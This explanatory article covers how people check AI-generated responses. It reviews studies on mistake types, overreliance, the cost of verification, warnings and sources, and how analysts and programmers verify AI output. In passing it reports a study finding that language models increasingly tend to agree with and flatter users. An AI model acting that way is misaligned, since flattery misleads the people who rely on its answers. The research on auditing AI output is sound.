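# Checking AI responses: how users decide to accept, repair or rethink what they asked for

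## What auditing an AI response means

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, tables, computer code or images from a person's request, or prompt. Many of these systems display a warning that the response may be wrong, so the person has to check it and decide whether to use it, fix it or ask for something else. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) calls this step the audit, meaning a systematic review of one piece of AI-generated content. Twelve people at Microsoft Research wrote the paper after an internal workshop. It is mainly about co-audit tools, meaning any tools that help a person with the review, but it first describes what the person does.

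### The prompt-response-audit cycle

The user starts with an intent, which is whatever they want from the system, and writes a prompt to express it. The system generates a response, sometimes with the help of other software, such as a paragraph, a spreadsheet formula or a set of actions. The user then compares the response with their intent rather than with the prompt, because few prompts spell out everything the user wants.

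Gordon and colleagues list three findings that an audit can reach, and one audit can reach more than one of them:

- **A.** The response satisfies the intent. The cycle ends.
- **B.** The response contains a mistake. The user repairs it by hand or with a new prompt, and the intent stays as it was.
- **C.** The intent itself was mistaken. The user refines it, then writes a new prompt or alters the response by hand.

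Suppose a team lead wants to tell an absent colleague what happened in a budget meeting, so she asks a meeting assistant to summarise the transcript. If she reads the summary and finds what the colleague needs, that is finding A, and she sends it on. If the summary says the team approved a new supplier, but she remembers only that two people liked the idea, that is finding B. She can then correct the sentence herself or prompt again, asking for proposals and decisions under separate headings.

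Finding C can arise even when every line of the summary is accurate. Halfway down the page, she realises that her colleague needs a list of tasks with names and dates rather than an account of the discussion. She now wants a different document, which she could not have got by correcting the summary.

Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues give a smaller example in a later version of *Co-audit* for the PLATEAU workshop on programming and human-computer interaction. A user asks for a "polite" email and gets a draft containing the word "demand". A checking tool flags the word as impolite. After thinking it over, the user decides the word is fine and realizes they wanted a "formal" email all along, so a warning about a possible mistake leads them to change their intent. The workshop version sets finding C aside as too broad a problem and covers only cases where the intent is right and the response is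 wrong.

Glassman (2023) describes a similar cycle in *Designing Interfaces for Human-Computer Communication*, treating the exchange as a looping conversation. A person (a) forms an intent and (b) expresses it. The AI system (c) infers a meaning, perhaps after asking for clarification, and (d) shows that meaning or its result. The person then (e) recognises whether the interpretation fits the intent. They may also (f) revise their understanding of what the system can do, (g) revise their understanding of the situation it is working in, (h) confirm or refine the intent, and (i) reword the request.

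Gordon and colleagues place their prompt at (b), their response at (c) and (d), and their audit at (e) through (i). Findings A and B belong to (e), and finding C to (h). Gordon and colleagues concede that their cycle gives little weight to (f) and (g), the learning that carries over to the next request. Glassman explains that only the user can decide whether the system has understood, because nobody else has as much access to the user's goals, values and circumstances. She adds that the user may work out what they wanted along the way and write the final version unaided, even though the system never understood it.

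### What counts as a mistake

Gordon and colleagues define a mistake as any part of a response that does not match the user's intent. This includes false statements, but also a summary that leaves out an important point, a story that mixes up its characters, and a portrait with a six-fingered hand. In a podcast about the paper, *Abstracts*, Huizinga, Gordon and Negreanu (2023) add the example of Python code that works on positive numbers but fails on negative ones.

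A true statement can also be a mistake. The workshop version gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Eritrea and is told that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. (The answer may still be useful if the user is compiling a list of African capitals.) A harder example in the same version is a summary of documents on university admissions that leans against one group. The slant is a mistake if the user assumed that a summary should be fair, but not if they wanted a faithful digest of slanted documents. One limitation of this definition is that a user who wants a biased text and gets one has nothing to correct. This kind of audit doesn't address whether the text harms anyone else.

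The team lead might face failures like those found in research on meeting assistants. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) had an AI system generate questions about 20 meeting transcripts, put the questions to three OpenAI models, and had another AI score the answers. They collected 1,049 failures and sorted them into eight types.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Share |
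|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | A vague remark becomes a firm claim | 27.3% |
| Unjustified quantification | The answer gives an exact count or a "complete" list without support | 16.9% |
| Speaker misattribution | A statement goes to the wrong person | 16.0% |
| Overstated decision | Tentative talk becomes an agreed outcome | 13.4% |
| Fabricated action item | Someone acquires a task or deadline that nobody assigned | 10.4% |
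| False order of events | The answer gets "who first" or "when" wrong | 8.6% |
| Mischaracterised reasons | A speaker's stance gets the wrong motive | 4.0% |
| Unsupported list of participants | The answer names a set of speakers without support | 3.3% |

Most of these distort something somebody said, which makes them harder to spot than a complete invention. The table has no row for omissions, but they matter too. When Khairy and colleagues told their evaluator to score only faithfulness to the transcript and ignore completeness, the share of questions that exposed a failure fell from 7.1% to 5.2% on a sample of five transcripts. A reader who only checks each sentence against the transcript would also miss omissions.

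Misread requests are even harder to notice, because a response can be accurate and complete but address the wrong thing. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. One of their categories, the "silent mismatch", covers responses that serve a different goal from the user's but look plausible enough that nobody points it out. Silent mismatches outnumbered all the failures that users openly complained about.

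### Objective standards and taste

Users can audit some AI responses against a fixed standard. A budget, for example, has one correct grand total. A request for a sorting program has endlessly many correct answers, but anyone with the skill can check whether a given program sorts. Gordon and colleagues note that a slide design or an essay has just as wide a range of acceptable responses, and that the user judges what is acceptable. They are less sure that creative work needs checking tools at all, since it has no right answer, though they think a critique of a novel's weak points would still help its author.

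Many ordinary requests mix the two. The team lead can settle a dispute about whether the team approved the supplier by opening the transcript. The transcript can't settle whether the summary is too long or dwells on the wrong topic, because that depends on who will read it. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) bases its evaluation method on this point. The method scores a meeting summary for its fit to a particular reader, so the same text can suit one person and fail another.

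### Why auditing is difficult

Gordon and colleagues give three reasons. One is that developers cannot remove every mistake before the response reaches the user. In 2023 they cited OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a data analysis tool that had scored 104 out of 116 on a data science exam. Systems have improved since then. When Potts and Sudhof ran 2,000 of the old ChatGPT prompts through four newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%.

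The kinds of mistakes models make have also changed. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invent references. Three weaknesses got worse, including a tendency to agree with the user. The claim from 2023 still holds, but a user who learned then to look for fake citations is now checking for the wrong mistake.

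Another reason is that AI mistakes follow different patterns from human ones. Someone checking a colleague's minutes can consider what the colleague was trying to do, whether they had a reason to slant the account, and what people usually get wrong when they take notes. With an AI system, the checker has no motive to reason from. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, increase with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. They argue that language models err at seemingly random points and sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

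"Random" is probably too strong a word. Failures clustered in the meeting study by Khairy and colleagues, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about informal product design meetings and 3.4% of questions about parliamentary sessions. But the clusters may not be where a person would expect them. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier", which Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* as failure on tasks that people find easy alongside success on tasks they find hard.

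Two medical comparisons show that AI text can match human text on correctness and still differ from it in other ways. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists graded research summaries without knowing who or what had written them. For correctness, the experts' summaries scored 9.14 out of 10 and those of the best AI model, Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 9.12. The specialists still picked out the expert's summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. A few recognised the human text by its typos and grammar slips, and a few recognised AI text because it wrongly described itself as a systematic review. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries. The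 AI versions were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. A doctor who checks such a summary only for wrong facts could therefore miss important omissions.

The remaining reason concerns what happens after the user finds a mistake. The system may have misinterpreted the request, or it may have interpreted it properly and carried it out badly, and the remedies differ. Gordon and colleagues list the options as changing the prompt, working with the flawed response, or giving up on the tool for that task. Colleagues sort out a misunderstanding by talking, while users of conventional software tend to ask whether they pressed the right button. A system that accepts plain language encourages users to treat it like a colleague, although it isn't one, and Anthis and colleagues note that users are often unsure whether they or the tool caused the error. If the team lead's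 summary omits the one item she cared about, she can't tell from the omission alone whether a better prompt would have included it.

### Audits of systems and benchmark tests

The word "audit" has an older and more common use in AI. Gordon and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of an algorithmic audit as a process that an organisation runs to check whether the way it builds and deploys an AI system meets its ethical standards. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) belongs to that tradition. Its participants, who included practitioners in AI evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults), examined records of such attacks to see what they would need before acting on those records. They were concerned with the system, whereas the team lead is checking a single summary.

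Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scored answers, also measure systems. Khairy and colleagues turned their meeting questions into a benchmark, which a buyer could use to choose between assistants, but the team lead can't use it to find out whether her summary is among the good ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable. A high benchmark score is a reason to expect finding A, but it doesn't replace checking the response.

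### Overreliance and underreliance

An audit can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting a response, or part of one, that is wrong, as when the team lead sends off the summary with the supplier's approval still in it. Underreliance is rejecting or altering a response that is right, as when she "corrects" an accurate line because she misremembers the meeting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997. Underreliance gets less study, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says it can do as much harm.

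*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person does with a given response. Research in this area aims for appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system lacks that ability, even though most of their answers will be correct.

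Outside observers have trouble seeing either failure. Potts and Sudhof found that in 79% of the failed ChatGPT conversations, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. This silence is weak evidence of overreliance, because although some of those users had surely been taken in, others may have noticed the problem and left. Of all the conversations, 63% ended after a single exchange, so they had no later message in which the user could object. Among longer failed conversations, the share with no open sign of a problem was 50%.

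The two terms also fit some tasks better than others. They come from experiments in which a person accepts or rejects advice that has a checkable answer. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) drops the terms when it studies essay writing, and sorts students by how they use the tool instead of by whether they were right to accept its text. The terms also fit Finding C awkwardly, because a team lead who sends an accurate prose summary to a colleague who needed a task list has not accepted a wrong response, at least judging by what she intended when she read it.

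## Deciding whether a response is worth checking

The team lead has to decide whether to check her meeting summary against the transcript. Reading the transcript takes time, and she may well find nothing wrong. Her decision depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how good she is at spotting it.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple model illustrates the choice. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from any study. Checking pays when

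**p × d × (L − R) > C**

- **p** is the chance that the response contains a consequential mistake.
- **d** is the chance that the check finds it.
- **L** is the loss if the mistake stands.
- **R** is the cost of repairing it.
- **C** is the verification cost, which the user pays whether or not there is anything to find.

The loss and the repair appear together because finding a mistake saves the user from the loss but leaves them with the repair.

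Suppose a mistake in the summary could lead the colleague who reads it to place an order with a supplier the team never approved, and undoing the order would cost $2,000. Correcting the summary would take $100 of the team lead's time, and checking it would take $40. She thinks there is a 5% chance of such a mistake and a 60% chance that she would notice it if she checked. Catching the mistake would save $1,900, so the expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,900, or $57. That is more than $40, so she should check.

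Now her company buys a better assistant, and the chance of a mistake drops to 3%. The benefit of checking falls to $34.20, so she should skip the check. Checking breaks even at a mistake rate of about 3.5%.

Over 1,000 summaries, the old assistant makes 50 consequential mistakes. She catches 30, and the other 20 reach her colleague. The better assistant makes only 30, but she has stopped checking, so all 30 reach her colleague, 10 more than before. She is still acting sensibly, because the average cost per summary, including checks, repairs and losses, falls from $83 to $60. But nobody notices the mistakes until an order goes wrong, and she no longer collects the evidence she would need to detect the mistake rate going back up.

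Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose loss she counts. If only $500 of the $2,000 would come out of her own budget, the benefit to her at the 5% rate is $12, and she has no selfish reason to check. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe this problem in workplaces, where one person has to correct output that another didn't check. They cite Deloitte Australia, which apologised for AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the federal government.

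### How the terms vary between tasks

In 2023, Gordon and colleagues listed eight ways in which the need for an audit varies by situation. They wrote it for designers of checking tools, but half of the list corresponds closely to the terms of the model.

| Dimension | How it varies | Term it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | A flaw in an image is often obvious at a glance, while a flaw in several hundred lines of data analysis code is not | d and C |
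| Cost of error | A wrong spreadsheet formula may do no harm in a rough exploration and great harm behind a major business decision | L |
| Frequency of audit | Some work needs a quick look at every output, and other work needs one thorough review at a milestone | C, paid each time |
| User's expertise | A doctor and a patient face different difficulties in judging the same suggested treatment | d and C |

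The frequency of checking matters because costs add up. A $40 check is affordable for a weekly report but not for every message. Gordon and colleagues therefore want constant checks to be as light as a spelling checker, but they allow for denser tools when people review only finished documents.

Their other dimensions are how precisely the task defines a right answer, the role the AI system plays (a partner in writing code, say, or a critic of someone's presentation), the volume of material, and whether colleagues share the checking. Volume may now be the most pressing, because AI systems let one person produce far more text and code than before, but people don't read any faster. Gordon and colleagues also propose a test for any checking tool, borrowed from work on mathematically verifying software. Over a week, the tool should save its users at least as much time as they put into it.

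The chance of a mistake is not a separate dimension in their list. It is also the factor that ordinary users are least able to estimate, because it varies with both the task and the system.

### Whether people respond to these costs

Earlier experiments found that people accepted wrong AI advice about as often when it came with an explanation as when it didn't. Some researchers attributed this to mental biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested instead that people choose, perhaps without much reflection, between relying on the AI and making the effort to engage with the task. On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

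Five studies tested the idea on 731 people. Each participant had to pick which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

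When no route was drawn, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones, which took the most work to solve unaided. The researchers hadn't predicted the lack of a difference in medium mazes. They suspect those mazes weren't hard enough for the route to save much effort.

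The form of the explanation mattered too. Participants who got the route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw it drawn, and about as many as those who got no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.

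In another study, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they also accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. A final study measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. They gave up more for a drawn route than for written directions, and more for medium mazes than for easy ones.

These results fit the model well, but the setting made checking unusually easy. A drawn route contains everything a person needs to confirm or reject the answer, while a language model's written justification usually doesn't and may itself be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants only accurate accounts of the AI's route, and they leave open whether the findings apply to high-stakes decisions or to generated text with no single right answer.

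*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to office work. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors.

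They varied three things at random:

- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- For half, the figures in the first three tables were all right. For the others, they were all wrong.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

The scores came from the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

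People who had to type in a correction flagged fewer figures. They let more errors through but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. When the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and time spent, this group still flagged fewer figures, but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

So the extra chore made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall. It could still do harm, because a missed error and a false alarm lower an accuracy score equally. If a missed error costs $2,000 and a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve, the group that flags less can match the other group's accuracy and still cost its employer more. The illustrative model leaves out false alarms, and a fuller version would subtract the losses they cause from the benefit of checking.

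Participants received a flat £1.95 for the task, so a missed error cost them nothing unless they were competing for the bonus. With so little to lose, the few seconds it takes to type a corrected number can change their decision. That effort should hardly affect a decision when real money is at stake. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge a figure and another correct it.

The bonus had no consistent effect, which seems to conflict with the maze study, but the two payments were very different. Maze solvers earned 50 cents for each right answer, while the people reading emissions tables had a one-in-ten chance, on average, of winning 75 pence for the whole task. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the tables limited their scores. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like a misspelt number and about 77%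 of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, which a bonus can't teach.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half flagged more figures and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. People who liked AI missed more errors. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so another trait that goes with scepticism might explain part of the difference. Sceptics may look harder because they expect more mistakes. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how people judged the rest, so their initial views seem to have survived early evidence against them.

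### What people report about their own checking

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory is self-reported. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, income and other characteristics. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

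Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open-ended question about checking AI results, 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or never. These percentages describe only the people who answered this question and may not hold for Americans in general.

The reasons people gave match the terms of the model. Some check because they have seen the system get things wrong, or because the work is going to a client and an error would make them look foolish. Others don't check because they use AI only for entertainment, or because they trust it. Some objected to the time checking takes, including one who wrote "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." A few checked at first and stopped once the answers kept being right, as the team lead did with her better assistant.

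Eleven per cent said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This saves a lot of effort, but Kelley and colleagues worry that such users will skip the check when a response contains only errors that are hard to notice.

Self-reports can't show how often or how thoroughly people check, or whether they find anything. A "yes" might come from someone who opens every source or from someone who once searched for a date that looked odd. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Lockey and Gillespie asked about the opposite behaviour and found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The two surveys are compatible because the same person can check some answers and accept others unchecked.

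People can also quickly become willing to skip checks. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. The user must approve the system's work at several stages before it continues. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes and then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

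Islam and colleagues interpret the 22 high trust ratings as a willingness to accept summaries without checking them. That worry is reasonable, but the question measured only trust, and nobody observed what these people would do with a real review. People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust it more. The result is a problem for anyone who relies on compulsory approval steps, because a user can click the approval button without reading anything.

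### Warnings and sources

The usual remedy is a line of text under the response saying that AI can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues showed people sample messages and had them highlight the words they liked or disliked. People disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes but liked prompts to verify the results or double-check for accuracy. Some wanted to know how often the system is wrong, which topics it handles reliably, and how to check quickly. They wanted estimates of p and a lower C, which a general warning doesn't provide.

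People can dislike a warning that works, so these reactions don't show whether warnings are useful. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on behaviour and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they considered. In one randomised trial, medical students used ChatGPT to work through diagnoses, and those who saw the standard warning followed ChatGPT's advice about as much as those who didn't. In another experiment, telling participants in advance that AI was an unreliable source made them more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

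A warning that appears under every response gives the user no reason to check one response rather than another. More specific information seems to help. The review describes a study in which people learned where a particular AI system tended to fail and became better at finding its errors in three kinds of task.

Links to sources had more reliable effects than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues single out an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. The maze study's results on explanations pointed the other way, but its participants could test the drawn route immediately. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a written explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check, whereas a source gives the reader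 somewhere to check it.

Sources probably help because they make answers easier to check, but the evidence for this is indirect. Most of the studies in the review recorded whether people relied on an answer, but few recorded whether they doubted it or tried to verify it. A person who rejects a wrong answer may have opened the link or become wary for some other reason.

Even with a warning, the user doesn't necessarily bear the loss from a wrong answer. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

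### Knowing when to stop

The model treats a check as a single step that takes a known amount of effort, but the user also has to decide how long to keep checking. Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at Georgia Tech, discusses this in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). Someone writing a report can usually tell when it is done, or at least good enough for its purpose, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they could always read it again.

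The team lead could use the figures from the earlier example to decide when to stop checking. If she checks once and finds nothing, the chance that a mistake remains drops from 5% to about 2.1%. A second check of the same quality would then be worth about $23.50 but still cost $40, so she should stop after the first.

But this calculation requires knowing how well she checks, which she can't measure directly. If she finds no errors, she can't tell whether the summary has no errors or she missed some. Beck and colleagues found a similar lack of signals in their timing data, with participants spending an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a right one.

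A user who finds a mistake also has to correct it and check the correction, and may start to wonder what else is wrong. Feigh calls the total time and mental effort the "verification burden" and argues that it can cancel out the time AI saves. She cites a trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The figure covers their whole workflow, so it doesn't isolate the time spent checking, and the trial dates from 2025, when the tools were weaker. But the trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much time they are spending.

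Reliable systems make the stopping problem worse. Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to assume rare threats aren't there. People also get little satisfaction from a check that finds nothing, and they grow less vigilant around automation that usually works. In the model, a lower chance of a mistake can therefore also lower the chance of catching a mistake that is there. If the team lead's detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, her check would be worth only $38 even at the original 5% mistake rate, and she would do better to skip it.

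Feigh traces the difficulty to a problem that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation does much of the work but a person remains responsible for the result. She argues that employers who hold people accountable for AI-assisted work must give them the time, training and authority to check it. One executive assistant told Feigh that she now schedules time for checking because she has caught so many problems in AI-drafted itineraries and briefings. A fixed amount of time limits how long she checks, but reaching that limit doesn't mean the itinerary is right.

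## How people look for mistakes

To check a response, a person has to compare it with something, such as their own knowledge, a document, a second calculation or a colleague's opinion. What they compare it with limits which mistakes they can find. The invented examples below show, for each common check, one mistake a person would find and one they would miss.

| Check | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
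|---|---|---|
| Comparing with what one knows | The wrong deadline for the user's own project | The wrong deadline for a project the user has never heard of |
| Opening the cited source | A figure that doesn't appear in the source | A figure that appears there but is out of date |
| Consulting an independent source | A price that differs from the supplier's price list | An error that the response and the second source both took from the same press release |
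| Recalculating | A total that doesn't match the rows above it | A correct total of the wrong rows |
| Running or testing the output | Code that crashes on an empty file | Code that runs but averages the wrong column |
| Inspecting the steps | A filter that removes refunds the user wanted to count | A typing error in the original data, which correct steps carry through |
| Asking another person | A breach of a rule that only the finance team knows | A mismatch with a wish the user never explained to that person |

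### Where the evidence comes from

Some of these checks rely on material that the AI supplied. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) separates checks that stay within the exchange between user and AI from checks that bring in an independent point of comparison. The first kind includes running the generated code, looking at its output and asking the same AI to explain it. The second kind draws at least partly on something outside the exchange, such as a hand calculation, an older program that does the same job or a colleague's review.

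The difference matters most when the AI has misread the request. Its code and explanation will probably contain the same misreading, so they will be consistent with each other, and the code may run without errors.

Opening a cited source is only a partly independent check. The source exists apart from the response, but the AI chose it, so the user won't learn from it that better sources disagree. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week. In their written answers, 114 described comparing a response with outside sources, and only 23 described checking the sources it cited. This may be partly because some responses cited nothing. One nurse compared an AI-written pamphlet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. A job seeker visited the company websites an AI had listed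 and found that the companies had no opening of the kind he wanted.

### How researchers check AI-written code

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who write code to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. They collected 527 accounts in the summer of 2025, mostly from American universities, and could classify 506 of them. Many accounts mentioned more than one check.

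| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Using a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
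| Asking another person | 2.0% |
| Doing the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Comparing with another AI tool | 0.4% |

Running the code is the most common check and also one of the weakest, although how weak it is depends on the task. It is useful to someone who wants to get rid of an error message, because they can see whether the message still appears. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, it was the only check. But a change can make the message disappear by altering a part of the program that was correct, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell how often that happened.

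Researchers who wanted a chart usually checked it by looking at it. This is enough to confirm a change of colour, but it may not reveal that the code dropped some data before plotting it. People working on mathematical problems were more thorough. Most combined several checks, and only 7 of 59 relied only on running the code.

Users can learn much more from running code if they use data for which the right answers are easy to work out. One researcher made two short data files of this kind and ran the code on them. This tests whether the code is correct on those cases, whereas running it on the real data may show only that it doesn't crash.

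Surprisingly, people who had programmed for longer didn't report noticeably more checks, or different ones. But people with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves on the task they described, while more experienced people tended to trust themselves more.

Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. It rose with their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A colleague's assurance that code is fine is therefore poor evidence of how they checked it.

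Respondents gave brief recollections, so someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have studied the output carefully. Most weren't yet using agents that run, repair and test their own code, so how often people use each kind of check may have changed since.

### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched people check AI-generated data analyses instead of asking them about it afterwards. The participants were 22 professionals with experience of data analysis at a large software company. The researchers used OpenAI's Code Interpreter to produce ten analyses, most of which contained a mistake. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the original data, the intermediate tables and the result, but they couldn't send the AI further prompts.

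The researchers recorded 52 checks and distinguished two approaches. In a procedure check, the analyst follows the AI's explanation or code to see what it did. In a data check, the analyst looks at whether the data makes sense. Two analysts who checked the procedure for a question about flights saw that the AI had taken its steps in the wrong order. Another analyst, working on a question about television frequencies, started with the tables and found a problem in the frequency column.

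Analysts began with the procedure in 41 of the 52 checks. They typically moved to the data after noticing a possible problem. On 31 occasions an analyst had noticed something but hadn't yet confirmed a mistake. On 17 of these they turned to the data or stayed with it, including 13 when they switched from the procedure. Looking at the data is a sensible next step because it can confirm or rule out a mistake that an analyst only suspects from reading the code. One analyst who suspected that the AI had failed to group rows by flight code opened the final table to find out.

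An analyst who notices no issue has no such reason to switch. Analysts never noticed an issue in 18 of the 52 checks, but only 13 checks involved a correct analysis, so analysts seem to have missed the problem in at least five faulty analyses.

Following the AI's steps can also mislead the checker. One task asked how many items bought in November had been returned, and the AI counted units instead of distinct products. An analyst looked through the original data but also used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and accepted the AI's result because it matched. Gu and colleagues also saw another analyst distrust the result of the flights task at first, then find the AI's account of its steps reassuring.

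Percentages can add up correctly even when the AI has calculated the wrong thing. In a task about the languages of shows in each genre, one analyst said that percentages adding up to 100 would be reassuring at a glance. The AI's percentages did add up to 100, but across the languages in each genre, when they should have done so across the genres for each language.

Analysts could find mistakes without knowing Python, the language of the AI's code. Some translated the steps into SQL, a database language they knew better, and compared them with what they would have done. But all of them were more alert than an ordinary user because the session began with a practice task that contained a mistake.

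### Finding what is missing

Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the response shows what is missing. Another of the analysts' tasks was to find the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's data. The AI missed the products listed under the brand "Nivea Men", but its answer still looked like a normal list of five products.

One analyst compared the AI's list of the top five products with the original data. More than five products in the data had a rating of 5, so the list should have contained nothing lower, but it did. The analyst traced the steps to find out why and discovered the missing brand.

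Someone who checks a summary by comparing each sentence with the source can miss what the summary left out. To find omissions, the team lead would have to go through the meeting transcript and check whether each decision appears in her summary. That takes longer, because the transcript is longer than the summary and most of it doesn't matter.

A user can quickly check an AI summary of a meeting by counting the items it covers. If the agenda had six items and the summary covers five, she knows to look for the missing one. She can also write down what she expects to find before she reads the summary, so that its structure doesn't influence her list. Neither method will reveal that the summary left out a decision if it wasn't on the agenda and the team made it while she was out of the room.

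### When the user can't see the output

The same check can be easy for one person and almost impossible for another. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI tools on spreadsheets. All of them used screen readers, which convert on-screen content into speech or braille and make users move through a spreadsheet cell by cell. Some participants analysed and charted inflation figures for 162 countries, while others added formulas and formatting to a table of marks for 100 students.

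Every participant checked the AI's responses. Participants sorted and searched the cells, used what they already knew about the data, and asked the same AI or a different one questions. All but one said they would ask a sighted person about visual work.

Even so, about half of the visual mistakes went unnoticed. Of the 18 mistakes observed in the study, 15 were in visual tasks, such as a missing chart, a wrong data point or the wrong colour in a cell. With only 12 participants and 18 mistakes, the proportions are rough, but a lack of diligence can't explain the misses. A blind user can inspect a number or a formula directly, but often has to rely on another person or another AI to describe a chart. The researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues had the opposite experience, and one of them called a chart "literally visually validated".

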